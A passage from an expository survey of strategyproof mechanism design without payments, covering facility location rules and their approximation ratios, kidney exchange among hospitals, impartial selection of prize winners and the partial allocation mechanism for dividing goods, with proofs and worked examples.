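Procaccia and Tennenholtz do better with a lottery, which Cheng and Zhou call the Left-Right-Middle mechanism. It builds at the leftmost location with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the outermost agents are a distance $L$ apart, the expected maximum cost is

$$\tfrac14 L+\tfrac14 L+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac L2=\tfrac34 L .$$

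The optimum is $L/2$, so the ratio is 3/2.

An agent cannot bring the facility closer on average by lying. Suppose an agent claims to live beyond the right end and thereby moves that end by $\Delta$. With probability 1/4 the facility goes to the right end, which is now $\Delta$ further from the agent. With probability 1/2 it goes to the midpoint, which has moved by $\Delta/2$ and so is at most $\Delta/2$ closer. The average loss is therefore $\Delta/4$, and the average gain is at most $\Delta/4$. Only an agent who lives at one end of the interval can shorten it, and doing so brings no possible site closer to the agent's home.

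The lottery is strategyproof only in expectation, because an agent who knew that the draw had selected the midpoint would exaggerate as before.

No randomized rule has a ratio below 3/2, even if it only has to be strategyproof in expectation. Suppose there are agents at 0 and 1. The facility's distances from them add up to at least 1, so one of the agents has an expected distance of at least 1/2. Say it is the agent at 1, and suppose this agent lives at 2 instead. The facility's expected distance from the point 1 must still be at least 1/2, or an agent living at 1 would gain by reporting 2. The point 1 is now the midpoint between the agents, so the maximum cost is 1 plus the facility's distance from that point. The expected maximum cost is therefore at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

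Both this proof and the lottery assume that the facility must stand on the line. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, show that a deterministic rule achieves a ratio of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, if the agents live along a street but the town can build beside it. The site is level with the midpoint, and as far from the street as the midpoint is from either end. If the outermost reports are $l$ and $r$, Pythagoras' theorem gives an agent at $x$ a distance of

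$$\sqrt{\frac{(x-l)^2+(x-r)^2}{2}} .$$

Exaggerating only moves $l$ or $r$ further from $x$, which makes the distance longer. For residents at 0, 2 and 10, the library stands 5 units off the street, and the longest walk is about 7.1 instead of 5. Everyone would be better off with the library on the street at the midpoint, but placing it off the street discourages people from stretching the interval. Nguyễn and colleagues prove that $\sqrt2$ is the best possible ratio among rules that don't depend on the map's origin, orientation or scale.

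### What payments would achieve

Payments would eliminate the loss entirely. Procaccia and Tennenholtz suggest building at the midpoint and charging each agent the distance by which that agent's report moves it. Let $z$ be the midpoint of the other agents' reports and $y$ the midpoint once agent $i$ has reported. Agent $i$ pays $|y-z|$, so the walk and the payment together cost

$$|x_i-y|+|y-z|\;\ge\;|x_i-z| .$$

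The inequality is the triangle inequality, so it holds for every $y$ that agent $i$'s report could produce. An honest report makes the two sides equal because it puts $y$ between $x_i$ and $z$. If the agent lives within the range of the others, an honest report doesn't move the midpoint, and if the agent lives outside that range, it moves the midpoint part of the way towards the agent's home. The agent therefore can't do better by lying.

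With residents at 0, 2 and 10, the library goes to 5. Without the resident at 10, it would go to 1, so this resident walks 5 and pays 4, the distance the library moved, for a total of 9. If the resident claimed to live at 20, the library would go to 10 and the resident would not have to walk, but the payment would rise to 9, leaving the total unchanged.

The scheme requires every agent to value a unit of distance at one unit of money. A resident at 10 who minded walking more than that would still exaggerate, and one who minded it less would claim to live closer to the others to avoid the payment. A town that can neither charge its residents nor build off the street could also keep the midpoint rule and accept that people will lie. A later section examines this option.

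### Agents with several locations

The median is both truthful and optimal partly because each agent has only one location. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also consider agents who each have several locations, such as an estate agent responsible for many properties, and want a small total distance to them. Suppose that one agent has locations at 0, 1 and 1, and another has two at 0. The median of all five is 0, which gives the first agent a total distance of 2. If that agent reports all three locations at 1, the median moves to 1 and the agent's total distance falls to 1.

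Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia had already found that the best deterministic ratio for this problem is 3. Their rule replaces each of an agent's locations with the median of that agent's locations, then takes the median of the new list. An agent's favourite site is the median of their locations, so the rule already makes the change the agent would have made by lying, and the agent gains nothing by doing so.

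To illustrate the loss, suppose one agent has 51 properties at 0 and 50 at 1, and another has 101 properties at 1. The agents' medians are 0 and 1, so if the rule breaks ties to the left, it builds at 0. The total distance is then 151, compared with 51 if the facility were at 1.

Choosing one agent's median at random, with probability proportional to the number of locations that agent has, lowers the ratio to 2 for two agents with equally many locations. For $n$ agents with equally many locations, the ratio is $3-2/n$, so the advantage nearly disappears in a large group. The lottery is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose one agent has locations at −3, −2 and 1 and the other at −1, 2 and 3. If they report truthfully, each has an expected cost of 7. If both report that all their locations are at 0, the facility is placed there and each has a cost of 6.

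For the maximum cost, where each agent cares about their own most distant location, the ratios of 2 and 3/2 remain the best possible.

### Two facilities

Now suppose the town builds two libraries and each resident uses the nearer one. To minimize the social cost, a computer can try each of the $n-1$ ways to split the residents along the line into a left group and a right group, with a library at each group's median, and keep the best split. This is fast, but it is no longer strategyproof.

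Suppose one agent lives at −1, one at 1 and all the others at 0. The best pair of sites is 0 and either −1 or 1, which gives a total distance of 1. Say the rule chooses −1 and 0, so the agent at 1 is a distance of 1 from the nearest facility. If that agent reports 3/2 instead, the same sites appear to give a total distance of 3/2, while building at 0 and 3/2 appears to give only 1. The rule therefore builds at 0 and 3/2, and the lie reduces the agent's true distance from 1 to 1/2.

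Procaccia and Tennenholtz turn this example into a lower bound of about 3/2 for deterministic rules when there are many agents. Any rule with a good ratio has to build almost exactly at 0, which leaves one of the outer agents, say the one at 1, at a distance of about 1 from the nearest facility. If this agent reports 3/2 instead, a strategyproof rule must still keep both facilities at a distance of about 1 or more from the point 1. The second facility is then either near 2 or further right, or near 0 or further left. In the first case the agents at 3/2 and −1 together travel at least about 3/2, and in the second the agent at 3/2 alone travels at least that far. The optimal total distance for these reports is 1.

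The loss from requiring strategyproofness turned out to be far larger. The obvious strategyproof rule, Two-Extremes, builds at the leftmost and rightmost reported locations. The outermost agents have no reason to lie because each already has a facility at home, and any other agent who misreports can only push a facility further away. Suppose that one agent lives at 0, 98 live at 1, and one lives at 1,000. Under Two-Extremes, the 98 agents at 1 each travel a distance of 1, for a total of 98, while facilities at 1 and 1,000 would reduce the total to 1.

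In general, the ratio of Two-Extremes is $n-2$. The optimal solution divides the agents into a left and a right group. Within the left group, an agent's distance to the leftmost agent is at most the group's optimal cost, since the group's optimal facility must serve both. If the group has $m$ members, its cost under Two-Extremes is therefore at most $m-1$ times its optimal cost. The same bound holds for the right group, and each group has at most $n-1$ members.

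Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, proved that $n-2$ is the best possible ratio for deterministic strategyproof rules. With five or more agents, every such rule with a bounded ratio either is Two-Extremes or always places a facility at one particular agent's home. Two-Extremes is therefore the only one that treats all agents alike.

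Fotakis and Tzamos start their proof with three agents, two close together and the third far away. A bounded ratio requires one facility near the distant agent, so the other facility has to serve the pair. Placing it is a one-facility problem, and the rule must use one of Moulin's generalized medians. They show that the phantom report in this median can take only extreme positions. The facility then either always goes to the same agent or always goes to whichever member of the pair is further from the distant agent, as in Two-Extremes.

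*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, October 2026) still gave $n-2$ as the best deterministic ratio. The paper itself studies a different problem, in which the facilities are not interchangeable, everyone knows which of them each agent uses, and the designer must choose two different sites from a fixed list. For that problem, the best deterministic ratio on a line is exactly 7 for any number of agents.

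### Choosing two facilities at random

Randomization reduces the ratio for two interchangeable facilities from $n-2$ to a constant. The *Proportional mechanism*, which Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu introduced in 2010, picks one agent uniformly at random, picks a second with probability proportional to their distance from the first, and builds a facility at each agent's reported location. Its ratio is 4 on a line or in any other metric space.

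In the example with agents at 0, 1 and 1,000, the mechanism nearly always reaches the optimal outcome by picking one of the 98 agents at 1 as the anchor and then the agent at 1,000. The expected total distance from agents to their nearest facility is about 3.8, compared with 98 under Two-Extremes.

An agent might hope to improve their chances of being picked by claiming to live further from the anchor. To see why this doesn't help, take an agent at distance $d$ from the anchor, and let $D$ be the total distance from the anchor to the remaining agents. If one of those agents is picked, our agent's cost is at most $d$, since the anchor's facility is always available. Let $C$ be the sum of these costs, each multiplied by the picked agent's distance from the anchor, so that $C\le dD$. An honest agent's expected cost is

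$$\frac{C}{D+d},$$

because being picked costs nothing. If the agent instead reports a place that is $r$ from home and $d'$ from the anchor, the expected cost is

$$\frac{C+d'\min(r,d)}{D+d'} .$$

The denominator grows by $d'-d$, which is at most $r$ and at most $d'$. The new term in the numerator outweighs this growth, because a facility at the false location is $r$ away from the agent's true location. Cross-multiplying the two fractions and using $C\le dD$ shows that the lie never lowers the agent's expected cost. If the agent is the anchor, its cost from reporting truthfully is zero.

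For 16 years, nobody improved on the ratio of 4 or on a lower bound of 1.045 for randomized rules. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, August 2026) improved both. It introduced the *Global Pair* mechanism, which chooses a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them. The mechanism is strategyproof in expectation in Euclidean spaces, which include the line and the plane, but not in every space with a notion of distance.

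Global Pair also has a ratio of 4, but it does badly on different inputs. Ma and Peng define a number $h$ between 0 and 1 that measures how widely the agents spread around their optimal facilities, compared with the distance between those facilities. Global Pair costs at most $3+h$ times the optimum, and the Proportional mechanism costs at most $4-h/2$ times the optimum. Running the Proportional mechanism with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3 makes $h$ cancel:

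$$\tfrac23\Big(4-\tfrac h2\Big)+\tfrac13\,(3+h)=\tfrac{11}{3}\approx 3.67 .$$

Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, independently discovered the same mixture and analysed it more precisely on the line. The mixture does best when it uses the Proportional mechanism with probability about 0.52, which gives a ratio of $(74+4\sqrt3)/23$, or about 3.519. No other fixed mixture of these two mechanisms does better, so a better ratio requires a new rule or a mixture that depends on the reports.

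Ma and Peng's lower bound compares two situations. In the first, $m$ agents live at 0, another $m$ at 1, and a smaller number $k$ at 1/2. The best sites are 0 and 1, with a cost of $k/2$. In the second, one of the middle agents reports $-m$. The best sites are then $-m$ and 1/2, with a cost of $m$. A rule close to optimal in both situations would keep its facilities away from 1/2 in the first and build one there in the second, so a middle agent would gain by falsely reporting $-m$.

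Let $a$ be the expected distance from the point 1/2 to the nearest facility in the first situation. Two facilities cannot be close to 0, 1/2 and 1 all at once, and the distances from these points to the nearest facility add up to at least 1/2. The cost in the first situation is therefore at least

$$m\Big(\tfrac12-a\Big)+ka .$$

Strategyproofness requires the facility's expected distance from 1/2 to be at least $a$ in the second situation. The $k-1$ agents still at 1/2 are each at least that far from it in expectation, so the expected total distance is at least $m+(k-1)a$. The rule therefore does badly in the first situation if $a$ is small and in the second if $a$ is large. With 1,000 agents at each end and 586 in the middle, the best compromise is $a\approx0.35$, which gives a total distance about 1.207 times the optimum in both situations. As the groups grow, the bound approaches $(1+\sqrt2)/2$.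 The older proof moved only a single isolated agent, so preventing that agent from lying did not increase the distances of a whole group.

On the line, then, the best possible ratio lies somewhere between 1.207 and 3.519.

For the maximum cost, the range is much narrower. Two-Extremes has a ratio of 2, which is again the best a deterministic rule can do, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz lower it to 5/3 with a lottery. They split the agents at the midpoint of the whole interval and let $D$ be the length of the longer group. The best possible maximum cost is $D/2$. The lottery then selects two sites at once:

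- the two ends, with probability 1/2
- the points $D$ inward from each end, with probability 1/6
- the points $D/2$ inward from each end, with probability 1/3

The expected maximum cost is at most $\tfrac12D+\tfrac16D+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac D2=\tfrac56D$.

These uneven probabilities make lying unprofitable. If an agent on the left claims to live $\Delta$ beyond the left end, that end moves $\Delta$ away with probability 1/2, and the other possible sites come at most $\Delta$ closer with a combined probability of 1/2. If a lie lengthens $D$ by $\Delta$ without moving the left end, the innermost site moves $\Delta$ away with probability 1/6, and the site halfway to it comes at most $\Delta/2$ closer with probability 1/3. The agent gains nothing in either case. The lower bound of 3/2 from the one-facility problem still applies, because a distant extra agent can occupy the second facility.

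### Three or more facilities

Fotakis and Tzamos prove that with three or more facilities, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats agents alike has a bounded approximation ratio for either the social cost or the maximum cost. This holds even when there is only one more agent than there are facilities.

Randomized rules do better. Chan and colleagues' survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) describes the Equal Cost mechanism of Fotakis and Tzamos, which works for any number of facilities and has a ratio of 2 for the maximum cost and $n$ for the social cost. It was not known until August 2026 whether a constant ratio was possible for the social cost with three facilities.

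Two similar rules followed, one from Jia and one from Aziz and colleagues. Jia's *Product-Gap* mechanism considers every set of three agents and chooses one set with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between neighbours in the set. The calculation for agents at 0, 1, 4 and 7 is as follows.

| Sites | Product of the gaps | Probability | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10% | 3 |
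| 0, 1, 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 20% | 3 |
| 0, 4, 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 40% | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 30% | 1 |

The rule favours sets that are spread out. Its expected cost here is 1.6, compared with an optimum of 1. Jia proves that the rule is strategyproof in expectation and has a ratio of 6. Aziz and colleagues first choose one agent uniformly at random and then use the same products to choose the other two, which gives a ratio of 8. They state that ChatGPT discovered their mechanism and proved the results.

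Both rules generalize to more facilities, and their ratios for honest reports still don't depend on the number of agents. But with four or more facilities, agents can gain by lying. Fotakis and Tzamos had earlier avoided this difficulty by requiring an agent whose reported location gets a facility to use that facility, even when another one is nearer. With this change to the problem, a strategyproof rule with a ratio of $4k$ exists for any number $k$ of facilities. Lying is then risky because the agent may have to travel to the false location.

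The table gives the best ratios for the ordinary problem on a line, where agents always use the nearest facility. A range means that the exact value is unknown. The "none" entries apply to rules that treat all agents alike.

| Facilities | Social cost, deterministic | Social cost, randomized | Maximum cost, deterministic | Maximum cost, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | $n-2$ | 1.207 to 3.519 | 2 | 1.5 to 1.667 |
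| 3 | none | at most 6 | none | at most 2 |
| 4 or more | none | at most $n$ | none | at most 2 |

### One facility in the plane

When locations lie in the plane rather than on a line, choosing the site that minimizes the total distance is no longer strategyproof, even for one facility. A simple substitute is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of the east-west coordinates and the median of the north-south coordinates separately. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) that its approximation ratio for an odd number $n$ of agents is $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{n^2+1}/(n+1)$. This approaches $\sqrt2$ as $n$ grows, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a single bound below $\sqrt2$ that holds for every number of agents.

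*Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) improves on this by rotating the coordinate axes by a random angle before taking the medians. The rule is strategyproof for every angle, and the angle doesn't depend on the reports, so the randomized rule is universally strategyproof. The ratio falls to $4/\pi$, about 1.27.

Both ratios arise because the coordinate-wise median minimizes the total distance for people who can travel only parallel to the axes, as on a street grid. The shortest grid route is between 1 and $\sqrt2$ times as long as the straight line, which accounts for the ratio for fixed axes. Averaged over all angles of the grid, it is $4/\pi$ times as long, which accounts for the other ratio.

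Barak also shows that no rule that always builds at some agent's reported location can beat $4/\pi$, though other randomized rules might. In *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, Song (2026) calculates the exact ratio of the rotated median for related objectives that give more weight to long distances, but likewise leaves open what the best randomized rule could achieve.

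For the maximum cost, building at a fixed agent's location still gives a ratio of 2, the best possible for a deterministic mechanism. Lotteries help much less than on the line. The usual lottery, the *Centroid mechanism*, builds at the average of the reported locations with probability 1/2 and at a random agent's location otherwise, which gives a ratio of $2-1/n$. Nguyễn and colleagues improve this slightly, from 1.99 to about 1.984 for 100 agents.

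*Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the best lower bound for the plane was 1.118 before a series of papers in 2026. Nguyễn and colleagues raise it to about 1.605 for large groups. With only two agents, a lottery achieves $\sqrt2$, less than the 3/2 possible on the line. The lottery treats the agents' locations as opposite corners of a square and builds the facility at one of the other two corners, each with probability 1/2.

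Lotteries lose their advantage in spaces with many dimensions, which can represent opinions on many issues at once. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (Hastings and Ivkov, 2026) proves that the lower bound for strategyproof lotteries approaches 2 as the numbers of dimensions and agents grow. The proof starts with two groups of agents at different points and takes the one that is further from the facility on average. It scatters this group in several new directions at right angles to the existing ones. Strategyproofness prevents the facility from moving closer, on average, to the point the group left, so at least one of the new locations is even further away. Repeating this step many times produces a profile on which any strategyproof lottery has a maximum cost close to twice the optimum.

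## Kidney exchange, peer selection and dividing goods without payments

Procaccia and Tennenholtz list matching, selection and item allocation among the areas where others have since used approximation in place of payments. In the problems below, a computer can find the best outcome quickly, so any loss comes from incentives.

### Hospitals that hide patients

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is incompatible. Two such patient-donor pairs can exchange kidneys if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. An exchange programme collects pairs from many hospitals and tries to arrange as many exchanges as possible. If each exchange involves only two pairs, a standard matching algorithm finds the largest possible set of exchanges in polynomial time.

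But each hospital wants kidneys for as many of its own patients as possible. It cannot lie about compatibility, which anyone can check, but it can keep some pairs off the programme's list and arrange exchanges among them itself. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) cites reports from the Alliance for Paired Donation, an exchange programme, that hospitals perform internal exchanges instead of the ones assigned to them. An exchange programme cannot pay hospitals to report all their pairs, because almost all countries prohibit payments for organs.

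An example by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver shows why a hospital can gain by hiding pairs. Seven pairs are arranged in a row, and each is compatible only with its neighbours. The pairs belong to hospitals A and B as follows.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A | B | B | A | A | A | B |

At most three exchanges are possible, so at least one patient goes without a kidney. If it is one of A's patients, A can hide pairs 5 and 6 and arrange an exchange between them. This leaves the programme with pairs 1 to 4 in a row and pair 7 on its own, so it matches the most pairs by matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. All four of A's patients now get kidneys. If one of B's patients goes without instead, B can hide pairs 2 and 3 and arrange an exchange between them. The programme then matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all three of B's patients get kidneys. If both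 hospitals hide pairs at once, pairs 1, 4 and 7 have no partners left, and only four patients get kidneys instead of six.

The same example gives a lower bound of 2 for deterministic strategyproof mechanisms. Suppose the mechanism leaves out one of A's patients when both hospitals report everything. If A hides pairs 5 and 6, two exchanges are still possible, but the mechanism can make at most one of them, because A would gain from hiding the pairs if it made both. The same argument applies to B if the mechanism leaves out one of B's patients.

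### Mix and Match

The journal version of *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) achieves this ratio for two hospitals with a simple rule. The programme considers only solutions that contain as many internal exchanges as each hospital could make on its own, and picks the one with the most exchanges in total. In the row of seven, it matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7, and leaves pair 1 unmatched. If A hides pairs 5 and 6, the programme makes only the exchange between 2 and 3, and A ends up with two kidneys instead of three.

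The rule never leaves two pairs without a kidney if they could exchange with each other. Each exchange it makes can therefore block at most two exchanges in the best solution, as in Dughmi and Ghosh's greedy assignment of jobs, so the ratio is at most 2.

With three or more hospitals, this rule is no longer strategyproof. The Mix-and-Match mechanism restores strategyproofness by assigning each hospital to one of two sides with a coin toss. It then applies the rule but allows exchanges only within a hospital or between hospitals on opposite sides.

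The sides help because they limit how the exchanges made when a hospital is honest can differ from those made when it hides pairs. The exchanges that appear in only one of these two solutions form chains that alternate between "honest" and "hiding" exchanges. Inside each of the other hospitals, a chain has an even number of exchanges, because both solutions contain the maximum number of internal exchanges there. The exchanges between hospitals therefore also alternate. A chain that leaves the first hospital must cross between the two sides an even number of times to return, so if it leaves through a "hiding" exchange, it returns through an "honest" one, and the hospital gains nothing. With three hospitals and no sides, a chain could return after three crossings, and the hospital could gain at both ends.

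Chains that do not return can give the hospital at most two extra outside exchanges. If the hospital loses an internal exchange by hiding patients, at least two fewer of its patients are matched internally, which cancels the gain. If it loses no internal exchange, Ashlagi and colleagues show that it still cannot gain. Their proof holds for any division into sides, so the mechanism is universally strategyproof.

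The expected number of exchanges is at least half of the maximum, even though the mechanism forbids about half of the exchanges between hospitals. Insisting on an internal exchange displaces at most two outside exchanges, and each of those would have been allowed only half the time, so on average the internal exchange makes up for them.

In Ashlagi and colleagues' simulations with realistic blood types, the mechanism came within about 3% of the maximum for two hospitals but did less well with more. With 20 hospitals of 20 pairs each, about 173 patients got kidneys, compared with a maximum of 202. If every hospital had first made all the internal exchanges it could and reported only the remaining pairs, 185 would have got them, so strategyproofness left more patients without kidneys than this kind of hiding would have. But hospitals might not settle on that behaviour, since it is not an equilibrium.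 A version without the two sides, but with the same guarantee of internal exchanges, reached about 95% of the maximum. That version is not strategyproof, but a given hospital could gain by withholding its internal exchanges in only 15% of cases, compared with 54% under the maximum matching.

### Later bounds for kidney exchange

*An improved 2-agent kidney exchange mechanism* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia, 2015) lowers the ratio to 3/2 for two hospitals. Its mechanism gives each internal exchange a weight of 1 and each exchange between hospitals a weight of 1/2. It finds the solutions with the highest total weight and tosses a coin to choose between the one with the fewest exchanges and the one with the most. For example, four pairs might be in a row, with the middle two at hospital B and the outer two at hospital A. One exchange between the middle pairs has the same weight as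 two exchanges between the hospitals, so the coin toss determines whether there are one or two exchanges.

The coin toss also removes a hospital's reason to hide pairs. If hiding lowers the total weight by $w$, counting the hidden exchanges, the hospital loses exactly $2w$ patients under one result of the toss and gains at most $2w$ under the other, so the mechanism is strategyproof in expectation. An earlier proposal, which tossed a coin between the two-hospital rule and an ordinary maximum matching, would have had a ratio of 4/3, but Caragiannis and colleagues show that it isn't strategyproof.

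They also use the row of seven to prove that no mechanism that is strategyproof in expectation can have a ratio below 5/4. Suppose A's patients get at most $4-u$ kidneys on average and B's at most $2+u$, where $u$ is between 0 and 1.

- If A's pairs 5 and 6 are missing, A can get at most $2-u$ kidneys on average, so the mechanism makes both possible exchanges with probability at most $1-u/2$. Its ratio is at least $4/(4-u)$.
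- If B's pairs 2 and 3 are missing, pair 7 can get a kidney with probability at most $u$. If A's pairs 4 and 5 are then missing too, only the exchange between 6 and 7 remains possible, and its probability can still be at most $u$, or A would gain by hiding 4 and 5. The ratio is at least $1/u$.

The two bounds are equal at $u=4/5$, where both are 5/4. For universally strategyproof mechanisms, the lower bound is 3/2.

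The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) still gives a ratio of 2 for any number of hospitals and 3/2 for two hospitals. For three or more hospitals, Ashlagi and colleagues did not find a deterministic strategyproof mechanism with a constant ratio, and conjectured that none exists.

Real programmes also arrange cycles of three or more pairs, which help more patients. Finding the best set of cycles is computationally hard, so computation and incentives are then both reasons to approximate. Longer cycles also increase the number of transplants that can be lost by putting internal exchanges first. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) gives an example in which one national exchange between two pairs blocks two international cycles, one through each pair. If those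 cycles have three pairs each, two patients get kidneys instead of six.

Hiding is a problem in other settings too. In *Selfish Knapsack* (Feigenbaum and Johnson, 2017), a scientist competing for time on a particle accelerator can withhold a small proposal so that the committee picks the scientist's larger one. The paper places this problem and kidney exchange in the same class. Its mechanism for two agents has a ratio of about 1.52 for the accelerator problem and also works for other problems in the class.

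### Members who vote on one another

Suppose the members of a club nominate one another for a prize, which should go to the member with the most nominations. Finding the winner takes only counting, but a member who wants to win may withhold a nomination from a close rival. To prevent this, a rule has to be *impartial*, meaning that a member's own nominations never affect their chance of winning. If members care only about winning, or at least put it first, impartiality is the same as strategyproofness.

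No deterministic impartial rule has a bounded ratio. Suppose Alice and Bob nominate each other and there are no other nominations. A rule with a bounded ratio must choose one of them, because any other winner would have no nominations. Say it chooses Alice. If Bob then withdraws his nomination of Alice, he still cannot win, because his own nominations do not affect his chances. But he is now the only member with a nomination, so the winner has none and the ratio is 1 divided by 0.

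Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, apply the same argument to lotteries. When Alice and Bob nominate each other, at least one of them, say Bob, wins with probability at most 1/2. If Bob withdraws his nomination of Alice, his chance of winning stays the same, but he is now the only one with a nomination. The winner therefore has at most half a nomination on average, while the maximum is one, so no impartial lottery can guarantee more than half of the maximum.

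An earlier rule by Alon and colleagues guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular member. It divides the members at random into voters and candidates and picks the candidate with the most nominations from the voters. The most popular member is a candidate half the time, and on average half of that member's nominations then come from voters.

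Fischer and Klimm achieve the full half by considering the members one at a time in random order and keeping one front-runner. A newcomer's score is the number of nominations from earlier members, not counting the front-runner's. If that score is at least as high as the front-runner's, the newcomer becomes the front-runner, and their score then includes any nomination from the old front-runner. The rule is impartial because it counts a nomination only after the member who made it can no longer win.

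If Alice nominates Bob and nobody else nominates anyone, Bob wins with probability 1/2, because he wins exactly when Alice comes before him in the order. If she does, he takes over with a score of 1, which no later member can match. If she comes after him, his score is 0 and a later member replaces him.

The rule does better when the most popular member has many nominations. Suppose Bob has $\Delta$ of them, and the random order spreads his supporters evenly. Let $s\Delta$ be the highest score that anyone else reaches. If Bob comes more than a fraction $s$ of the way through the order, his score is higher and he wins. Otherwise, the winner has at least $s\Delta$ nominations. The expected number is at least

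$$(1-s)\Delta+s\cdot s\Delta=(1-s+s^2)\,\Delta\;\ge\;\tfrac34\Delta .$$

*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) proves that the guarantee approaches 3/4 as $\Delta$ grows. Fischer and Klimm show that their bound never gets worse as $\Delta$ increases, so the worst case is a single nomination. That case matters less when every member must nominate exactly one other, and *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves a guarantee of 2/3 for this setting.

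Peer review of funding proposals is a natural application of impartial rules, but funders may also want reviewers to make an effort. An impartial rule gives them no reason to do so, although it also gives them no reason to lie. Fischer and Klimm describe a programme of the US National Science Foundation in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and an applicant's chance of funding depended partly on how well their reviews agreed with other people's. This deliberately broke impartiality to encourage careful reviews. The random-order rule also makes it hard to keep nominations secret, because it processes them one member at a time.

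### Withholding part of a share

Two teams at a company, Alice's and Bob's, share processor time and storage, and the company cannot charge them. Each team values the two resources together at 100 points. Alice's team values processor time and storage at 50 points each, while Bob's needs only processor time.

Points do not measure the same thing for both teams, so adding them up is questionable. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, instead aim for the *proportionally fair* allocation, which maximizes the product of the agents' values. If we switch from it to any other allocation, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. Here the proportionally fair allocation gives Alice's team all the storage, which they value at 50, and Bob's team all the processor time, which they value at 100.

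This allocation is the solution of a convex program, which computers can solve efficiently, but it is not strategyproof. If Alice's team claims to value processor time at 75 and storage at 25, it gets all the storage and a third of the processor time, which is worth about 67 to the team rather than the 50 it gets by reporting truthfully.

The *partial allocation mechanism* of Cole and colleagues computes the proportionally fair allocation $x^*$ from the reports, but lets each agent keep only a fraction of their share and throws the rest away. With equally important agents, agent $i$ keeps the fraction

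$$f_i=\frac{\prod_{j\ne i} r_j(x^*)}{\max_x\prod_{j\ne i} r_j(x)},$$

where $r_j$ is the valuation that agent $j$ reports. The numerator is the product of the others' values with agent $i$ present, and the denominator is the best they could have had without agent $i$.

If both teams are honest, Alice's team keeps all of its storage, because Bob's team gets everything it wants anyway. Bob's team keeps only half of its processor time, because its presence reduces the value for Alice's team from 100 to 50. If Alice's team lies as before, the value for Bob's team falls from 100 to about 67. Alice's team then keeps only two thirds of a bundle worth 67, which is about 44, or 6 points less than it gets by being honest.

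The proof resembles the one for VCG. A fraction $f_i$ of a bundle is worth $f_i$ times as much to the agent, so agent $i$ ends up with

$$f_i\,v_i(x^*)=\frac{v_i(x^*)\prod_{j\ne i} r_j(x^*)}{\max_x\prod_{j\ne i} r_j(x)} .$$

The denominator does not depend on agent $i$'s report. The numerator is the product that the mechanism maximizes when agent $i$ is honest, so no lie can increase it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and gives the VCG formula, with $-\log f_i$ in place of the payment.

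Every agent keeps at least a fraction $1/e$, about 37%, of their proportionally fair value. Suppose agent $i$ leaves and the others share everything in the best way, so that agent $j$'s value rises by a proportion $d_j$. Agent $i$ loses 100%, so by proportional fairness the other agents' gains $d_j$ add up to at most 1. The product of the factors $1+d_j$ is largest when the gains are equal, so

$$\frac1{f_i}=\prod_{j\ne i}(1+d_j)\le\Big(1+\frac1{n-1}\Big)^{n-1}<e .$$

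For two agents, the guarantee is 1/2. The worst case is a single good, which the agents would share equally whatever they reported, so none of them has a reason to lie. The mechanism still discards up to 63% of the good.

Cole and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee every agent more than a fraction $(n+1)/(2n)$ of their proportionally fair value, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows. Suppose there are many goods, and each agent has a different favourite that is worth about as much to them as all the rest together. The proportionally fair allocation gives each agent their favourite and $1/n$ of the rest, or $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2n}$ of the total value. If one agent instead claims to like all goods equally, proportional fairness would give them nearly all the goods except the others' favourites, so a mechanism that guarantees a fraction $\rho$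 must give them about a fraction $\rho$ of those goods. If the favourites are chosen suitably, this includes a fraction $\rho$ of the agent's own favourite. Any agent could therefore get about $\rho$ of the total value by lying, so a strategyproof mechanism must give honest agents at least as much. They cannot all get more than the proportionally fair allocation gives them, so $\rho$ is at most about $(n+1)/(2n)$.

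The guarantee is different if the company does want to maximize the sum of the points. In *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel give a mechanism for two agents that uses either the partial allocation or an equal split of every good, whichever has the higher total. This mechanism is still strategyproof and always achieves at least 2/3 of the maximum total. The two teams are a worst case, because both methods give 100 points out of a possible 150. With unlimited numbers of agents and goods, no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum total.

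### When preferences have no structure

In all of these problems, the designer knows a lot about what the agents want. A hospital wants kidneys for its own patients and doesn't care which exchanges provide them. A club member wants to be selected, and a team cares only about its own share. If agents could have any preferences over the outcomes, every deterministic strategyproof rule that can select any of three or more outcomes would be a dictatorship, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

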